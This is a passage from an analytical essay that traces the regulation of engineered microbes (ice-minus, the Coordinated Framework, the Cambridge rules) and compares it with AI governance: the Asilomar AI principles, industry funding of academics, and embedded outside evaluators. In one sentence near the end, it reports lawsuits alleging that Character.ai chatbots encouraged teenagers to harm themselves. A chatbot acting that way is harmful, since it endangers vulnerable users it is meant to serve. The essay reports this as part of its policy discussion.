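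The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled the gap by treating ice-minus as a pesticide, which brought the company under federal law. In 1984 it also claimed authority over other engineered microbes, arguing that a living organism could count as a "chemical substance". Wrubel, Krimsky and Anderson's *Regulatory Oversight of Genetically Engineered Microorganisms* (1997), citing *Biotechnics and Society*, reports that the EPA had at first questioned whether it had this power.

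Advanced Genetic Sciences then damaged its own case. In early 1986 the public learned that the company had the year before injected ice-minus into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters without permission for an outdoor test. The EPA fined the company and suspended its permit. The company had also planned to run its field test without telling local authorities. When residents found out, the county board of supervisors declared a moratorium. The Berkeley researchers met similar opposition at their site elsewhere in California.

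Both groups ran their tests in 1987. Wrubel and colleagues, again citing the book, count five years of regulatory review before then. Teams monitored the soil, air, water and plants in and around the sites. They found little risk, and the EPA relaxed its monitoring requirements for later tests. But the product never reached farmers. The company that took over Advanced Genetic Sciences found natural strains of *P. syringae* that lacked the ice gene and protected plants just as well. It registered those in 1992 and dropped the engineered strain, partly because it expected more trouble from regulators and local communities.

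Most people who assessed ice-minus considered it low-risk, since the researchers had only removed a gene and similar mutants already lived on leaves. It got so much scrutiny mainly because it was first and because of how the company behaved. The public hardly noticed the first field tests of engineered plants, which took place at about the same time.

### Why ecologists and molecular biologists disagreed

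Molecular biologists tended to judge an organism by the change they had made to it. They knew exactly which gene they had added or deleted, and they could argue that genetic engineering was therefore more predictable than older breeding methods. Farmers had also spread microbes on fields for about a century without apparent harm. Several researchers whom Wrubel and colleagues interviewed expected genetic changes to make a microbe less able to compete with its wild relatives.

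Ecologists put more weight on where the organism would go. A small genetic change can have a large effect if it lets a microbe live in a new place or attack a new host, and nobody can collect the microbes after release. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria. Little was known about microbial ecology even ten years after the Asilomar organizers had pointed out the gap. In the ice-minus case, some critics raised a question that a small test plot could not have settled: whether ordinary *P. syringae* helps form ice in clouds, so that displacing it on a large scale might affect rainfall.

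Monsanto's work gave the ecologists a better example than ice-minus did. In 1985 the company applied to field-test a root bacterium carrying a gene for an insect toxin. Tests had shown that bacteria from infected insects could infect other insects. The EPA worried that the bacterium might spread to wild plants and kill insects that were not pests. It asked Monsanto to repeat some greenhouse experiments, and the company never ran the field test.

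Later experience gave more support to the molecular biologists' position on safety, but for a reason ecologists could have given them. Most of the engineered microbes struggled to survive against those already in the field. Wrubel and colleagues note that specialists in biological pest control had known how hard it is to establish an introduced organism, but molecular biologists had not appreciated this. Because the microbes survived poorly, the early products were safer than critics had feared but also less useful than their developers had promised.

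### The Coordinated Framework

The Reagan administration was not generally keen on regulation, but according to the journalist Yvonne Baskin, ecologists' concerns helped persuade it in 1984 to require federal oversight of all outdoor tests of recombinant organisms. The White House published the resulting policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986. Marchant (1988), in *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs*, wrote that it dealt mainly with deliberate release and was meant to clear up confusion about which agency did what.

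The framework created no new agency or statute. The Food and Drug Administration regulated drugs and foods, the EPA regulated microbial pesticides and some other microbes, and the Department of Agriculture regulated organisms that might be plant pests. Both the EPA and the Department of Agriculture reviewed a microbe that was a pesticide and a possible plant pest. Outside pesticides, the EPA mostly limited itself to "intergeneric" microbes, which combine genetic material from different genera (the grouping above species), because it reasoned that these were the most likely to have new combinations of traits. But a microbe can become dangerous without a gene from another genus, and critics objected that the definition let some organisms escape review.

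The EPA did not propose detailed rules for non-pesticide microbes until 1994. In 1993, one analyst of the pollution-cleanup industry complained that uncertainty about the rules had pushed companies toward natural organisms.

### Krimsky's alternative model

Under the framework, each agency decided whether a product was acceptable according to the laws it administered, but none had to ask whether society needed the product or whether something simpler would do. The NIH had defined its task just as narrowly. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged in 1981 that the government had never formally considered where recombinant DNA research might lead or whether scientists should do it at all.

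According to the publisher's description on preigu, Krimsky's alternative model of technology assessment was meant to fit environmental needs better. The ice-minus case is a reasonable test for any such model. An assessment that compared ways of preventing frost damage might have identified the natural strains before the five-year argument over the engineered one. It would also have needed ecologists at the start, when the developers were still choosing an organism. But in 1982 nobody knew how well any of these strains would work in a field, and finding out required the kind of test in dispute. In their 1997 paper, Krimsky and his coauthors more modestly recommended a strong program of ecological risk assessment to support the regulators.

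### Did regulation hold back useful products?

Henry Miller, a former Food and Drug Administration official, has long argued that regulators singled out genetic engineering without good reason and kept useful products from reaching the market. In *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that the once high hopes for engineered microbial pesticides and pollution-eating microbes were "dead and gone". He could fairly cite ice-minus, since the natural and engineered strains did the same job, but the natural one had an easier path to market because it had not been genetically engineered.

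Wrubel and colleagues tested the broader claim. American researchers had run more than 2,500 field releases of engineered plants by then, but fewer than 100 of engineered microbes. The team sent questionnaires to 19 companies and research institutions working on such microbes, got 13 back and interviewed many of the people involved. Early developers had indeed spent a great deal on regulation, but the cost fell as the EPA gained experience:

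| Developer and product | Share of research or project budget, early tests | Share around 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnica, later Research Seeds: nitrogen-fixing bacteria | Up to 50% | About 10% |
| Crop Genetics International: insect-killing bacteria for corn | About 30% | About 15% |
| Monsanto: root bacteria | About 15% | Ended in 1991 |
| American Cyanamid: insect viruses | None yet | About 1% |

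The researchers found only two cases, ice-minus and Monsanto's microbes, in which fear of regulation contributed to a decision to stop. More often, companies stopped because the product did not work well enough. Crop Genetics International's bacterium killed up to 80% of the corn borers attacking the plants, but treated corn yielded no more than untreated corn, so the company gave up.

This is decent evidence against Miller's strongest claim, but the sample has a serious weakness. The researchers built their list mostly from organizations that had already applied to the EPA, so they would have missed most of those that never tried. In a 1989 survey they cite, 23% of industry respondents and 16% of academics said regulatory policy had discouraged them from running field trials. Krimsky also had a long-standing position in the dispute. Most likely, regulation did hinder the first few developers,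 and most of the later failures had technical causes.

### The Cambridge rules

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, local regulation may even have helped the industry. The citizens' committee on which Krimsky sat recommended that the city write the NIH guidelines into law, and the city did, giving them a legal force they lacked in most of the country. *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (1990) reports that Cambridge also set up a biohazards committee to monitor the universities. In 1981 the city council made companies share the cost of enforcement. Councilor Sandra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

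Biogen still chose Cambridge in 1980. Its officials reasoned that residents had already argued the matter out and would not mistake its laboratory for a "monster plant", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980). Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston enabled the commercial industry to operate there, in what is now the densest biotechnology cluster in the world. In his account, as MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* summarizes it, lenders and developers would fund expensive laboratories only if they expected the work to remain legal. A settled ordinance gave them that assurance, whereas a city with no rules might still ban the work after the next scare.

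The argument is plausible, and Biogen's stated reasons support it. But Boston also had Harvard, MIT and several major hospitals, whose scientists would have attracted companies under almost any rules. The early uncertainty also did harm. During the insulin race, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain, which Yi connects to the Cambridge dispute. If local rules did help, it was probably after the city had settled on them, and Gilbert's group had lost the race by then.

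## What the history can show about AI companies and universities

Writers on AI often cite the history of recombinant DNA, but they usually mean the Asilomar conference of 1975, and their accounts stop about where *Biotechnics and Society* begins. When they cite Krimsky, they tend to cite his earlier book, *Genetic Alchemy*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a long comparison written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, quotes *Genetic Alchemy* repeatedly and lists a 2005 article by Krimsky on industrial biotechnology, but not *Biotechnics and Society* (1991). *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan 2024) cites Krimsky only for *Genetic Alchemy*, in a list of critics who thought the Asilomar approach relied too heavily on technical experts.

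Direct use of the 1991 book in AI debates therefore seems rare. The book's subject is still relevant, and Krimsky had already touched on it in 1982. In a passage Grace quotes, he complained that the Asilomar scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do and took "no cognizance of commercial ventures".

### Asilomar as a precedent for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that researchers may voluntarily accept prohibitions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites it as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous knowledge. The first claim is true, but the 1974 pause covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, so it is weak evidence that companies would give up their main line of work indefinitely.

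The most deliberate imitation came in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only AI meeting at the same conference center. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements on research, ethics and long-term issues. In March 2023 the institute cited them in an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. Development seemed to speed up anyway, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched an AI company.

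The 1974 letter worked much better than the 2023 letter, probably because its signatories included the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. Most of the 2023 signatories had no control over the training runs they wanted to stop. Commercial competition also mattered. Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's had become far harder to reach because the scientific community was larger and commercial pressure had intensified competition.

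Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 process strengthened industry's control of AI governance. They note that wealthy people and technology institutions with a stake in AI coordinated the process, while prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. For support on this point, they draw on Paul Berg rather than Krimsky. In 2008 Berg advised publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

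Blue and Hogan's complaint about who attended is fair. Their claim about industry control is harder to reconcile with the 2023 letter, which asked companies to stop the work they most wanted to do. They reply that the letter still assumed developers would shape the rules, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from what companies are already responsible for. These are reasonable objections to the letter's content, but they don't show that the companies benefited from the letter.

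### The anniversary meetings

Biologists had begun to doubt the Asilomar model well before AI researchers borrowed it. In 2000 Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had spoken at the first conference, organized a 25th-anniversary meeting that included many of the original organizers as well as historians, ethicists and officials. Blue and Hogan, drawing on a report in *Science*, write that the participants thought the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarized for consensus, and assurances about containment had not calmed the public over genetically modified food. They also thought that commercial interests had created conflicts that undermined the legitimacy of scientists governing themselves.

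This is close to Krimsky's view, and it carries some weight because the group included people who had built the system. But it is a judgment about whether outsiders could trust scientists with company ties, not evidence that those scientists had made worse decisions about safety.

AI and biotechnology was one of five topics at the 50th-anniversary Asilomar meeting in February 2025, which critics attacked before it began. In *Asilomar déjà vu?*, Stevens and Newman (2025) objected that its supporters included the drug company Amgen and Schmidt Sciences, which they described as seeking to capitalize on a "bioeconomy". The organizers said that funders had not directly influenced the meeting's design or aims. Stevens and Newman responded with Krimsky's observation that scientists typically do not think themselves susceptible to influences known to affect public officials.

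They also objected to the rules on participation. Journalists had to register, the organizers encouraged them to publish nothing until the end, and participants could declare any working discussion off the record. The organizers invited some critics of biotechnology but turned away at least one, a practicing scientist. Human genetic engineering was not on the agenda. Newman, the friend of Krimsky's who described his time on the RAC, has opposed much of this research for decades. His article documents limits on access but gives no example of a funder changing the program.

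One of the organizers, the historian Luis Campos, has since drawn attention to a more open model, the 1976 hearing in Cambridge where a protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes his 2026 essay in *Science* about the hearing. Campos thinks the questions people asked there about who should shape a new technology also apply to AI. The citizens' committee that followed the hearing, with Krimsky as a member, spent months on the subject before it recommended anything. The city could review the research this way because it took place in buildings within city limits. A city would have much less control over an AI model that residents use through the internet.

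### Company money and university researchers

A rough equivalent in computer science of Krimsky's 1991 count of company ties predates the current AI boom. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They checked whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, and then whether each had any financial tie at all, including a graduate fellowship, an internship or consulting work:

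| Group | Known tie | Known to have none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors: grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| All 267 professors: any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 |
| 49 professors who had published on AI ethics: grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| 49 professors who had published on AI ethics: any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 |

The headline figure was that 52% of professors had received company grants or awards, but it excludes those whose funding was unknown. Depending on how many of those 118 people had received such funding, the true share could be from 29% to 73%. The AI ethics results are more striking, since at least 65% of that group had some tie and only one person clearly had none.

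These figures aren't comparable with Krimsky's. The broader measure counts a single internship years earlier as a tie, whereas Krimsky counted founders, directors and major shareholders. The grants are more like the industrial support Blumenthal asked biologists about. Abdalla and Abdalla took their analogy from the tobacco industry rather than from biotechnology, and they admit it is imperfect. Lawsuits exposed documents showing what tobacco companies had intended, and no comparable documents exist for technology companies. They argue that money can steer research without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but they did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

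They also looked at 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI, and found ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. They want researchers to post their complete funding history online, and think anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the industry. But they concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems, so academics who want to do it may have to accept a conflict of interest.

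A more recent dispute is closer to what Krimsky studied. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by 17 researchers, called for a better understanding of AI risks and more transparency about how companies design and develop AI. It also argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations but named neither the authors nor the companies.

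Krimsky would have counted all five as having formal ties. Some of these roles were public knowledge, but a legislator reading the article could easily have missed them, and listing them would have taken only a few lines. Casper and colleagues have a strong case on this point. Their suggestion that the ties explain the argument is weaker, because they reported no such roles for the other 12 authors, who signed the same text.

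All 17 returned to the subject in *Science*, with three more coauthors. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. After discussions with two of the 17, Casper and colleagues had already argued for much the same thing, so the two sides may disagree less about policy than their dispute over disclosure suggests.

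### Researchers inside the companies

Most leading biologists who went into business kept their professorships. Harvard International Review identifies this as a key difference from AI, where most developers work for private companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that talent, computing power and data are concentrating in a small number of firms, and warns that universities could eventually lose their standing as independent contributors to knowledge. The paper acknowledges that industrial research is not new, citing Bell Labs. But academics who want to study a leading AI model now often need the cooperation of the company that built it, whereas in 1980 biotechnology companies were the ones that needed professors.

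Disclosure, the remedy Krimsky is best known for, does little about this, since researchers employed by Anthropic or Google normally say so on the first page of a paper. His worry about who would be left to give disinterested advice is more relevant. He exaggerated when he described biology as a field with no independent experts, but that description is probably closer to the truth for the small group of people who understand how the newest AI models work.

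Companies do much of the most influential research on AI safety, which makes it harder to argue that commerce simply corrupts research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

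Citations measure attention, and a paper from the maker of a famous model will attract some of it for that reason alone. Still, it is hard to argue that company researchers' work is worthless, since they have the models, the computing power and the records of how people use the models. Biotechnology firms that collaborated with star scientists also tended to have more products, so both fields support the idea that commercial science can be good science.

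The more serious objection concerns which questions companies choose to study. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on training and testing models before release and paid less attention to what happened afterwards. Only 4% of company papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. The researchers attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize problems with its own product. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Part of the explanation may be that companies hold the user logs and incident reports that outsiders would need for such research.

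Berg's warning that it is too late once corporate scientists dominate also looks too pessimistic, even for biology. A company was already planning to sell ice-minus when the EPA intervened, and the agency didn't need the scientists' agreement.

### Voluntary rules and outside evaluators

Writers on AI can be generous about how companies behaved under the NIH guidelines. Grace concluded that firms "apparently always" followed them, and did so more rigorously than most universities. She relied on the recollections of Berg and David Baltimore. Berg thought that neighbors would have picketed and closed a plant that ignored the rules, and that companies could more easily afford secure buildings. Those are good reasons to comply, but hardly anyone checked whether companies did. Berg and Baltimore also helped organize Asilomar, so they are not neutral witnesses to its success.

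In a 2011 interview that Grace reproduces, Berg said that Congress had been moving toward a ban until Genentech showed that the technique could make money, after which a ban looked "like shooting yourself in the foot". He may have remembered these events as closer together than they were, since Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, two years after the NIH first substantially loosened its rules.

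AI companies made voluntary commitments of their own on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies will be hiring their own auditors, who could start work before the minimum standards for internal controls are settled, since those are due a month later.

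Two agreements with outside evaluators go further than anything the NIH had with industry. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms compare with the NIH's voluntary scheme for companies as follows:

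| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who may publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH registration of company projects, from 1980 | The company, by choosing to register | The NIH, where freedom-of-information law required it | Papers it took back before registering |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | The assessors | Confidential information; it may also request delays |

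The main improvement is having someone present to notice violations. A resident evaluator with broad access would have been more likely to spot the UCSF plasmid breach than a university that relied on researchers to report themselves. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval is also stronger than the terms many companies gave university biologists, which often delayed publication.

The weakness is that each company decides which evaluators to admit. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, and both companies' arrangements are voluntary. An evaluator whose work depends on continued access has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict with the company, much as a professor does with a corporate sponsor. This doesn't mean that METR or the others will soften their findings. But the history of the NIH guidelines suggests that a clean record will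 mean little unless the evaluators could have found a violation and were free to report it.

### The hazards that did not appear

Opponents of strict AI rules can point out that the laboratory disasters people feared in 1974 never happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws the opposite lesson and credits careful containment for decades of research "without a single documented public health incident".

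The biological evidence mostly favors the first reading. There was no known harm after the NIH relaxed its rules, and Grace notes that the weakened *E. coli* strains were less disabled than their designers believed. If the hazards had been large, this weaker containment should have caused some harm. She concludes that Asilomar probably prevented little because the hazards were small, though improvements in general laboratory safety were still worth having.

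But this is almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is. The result depended on facts about bacteria and genes, many of which scientists learned after they had written the rules. The scientists who asked for caution also did not have to think disaster was likely, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify precaution. AI has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues cite nearly 30 copyright cases against developers and lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

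The Asilomar organizers planned to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. That works if early mistakes are small or reversible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI systems able to produce new scientific knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. If so, AI regulators would have less room to learn by trial and error than the NIH had, although the wide spread of an engineered pathogen would also have been irreversible.

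Casper and colleagues offer a more useful way to act on thin evidence. They distinguish rules about what AI developers may do from rules about how they work, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and let third parties assess risks. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay limits on what developers may do, but it is a reason to require registration, reporting and assessment, because these produce the missing evidence. By this standard, the NIH had better grounds for relaxing containment requirements than for giving up most registration and review.

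Any such rule must be enforceable, and the NIH had no way to enforce its rules on private companies. For AI, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes using computing power as the means of enforcement, since advanced systems need a great deal of it and it is much harder to copy than software. Having computers concentrated in a few firms makes universities more dependent on those firms, but it also gives a government fewer places to inspect.
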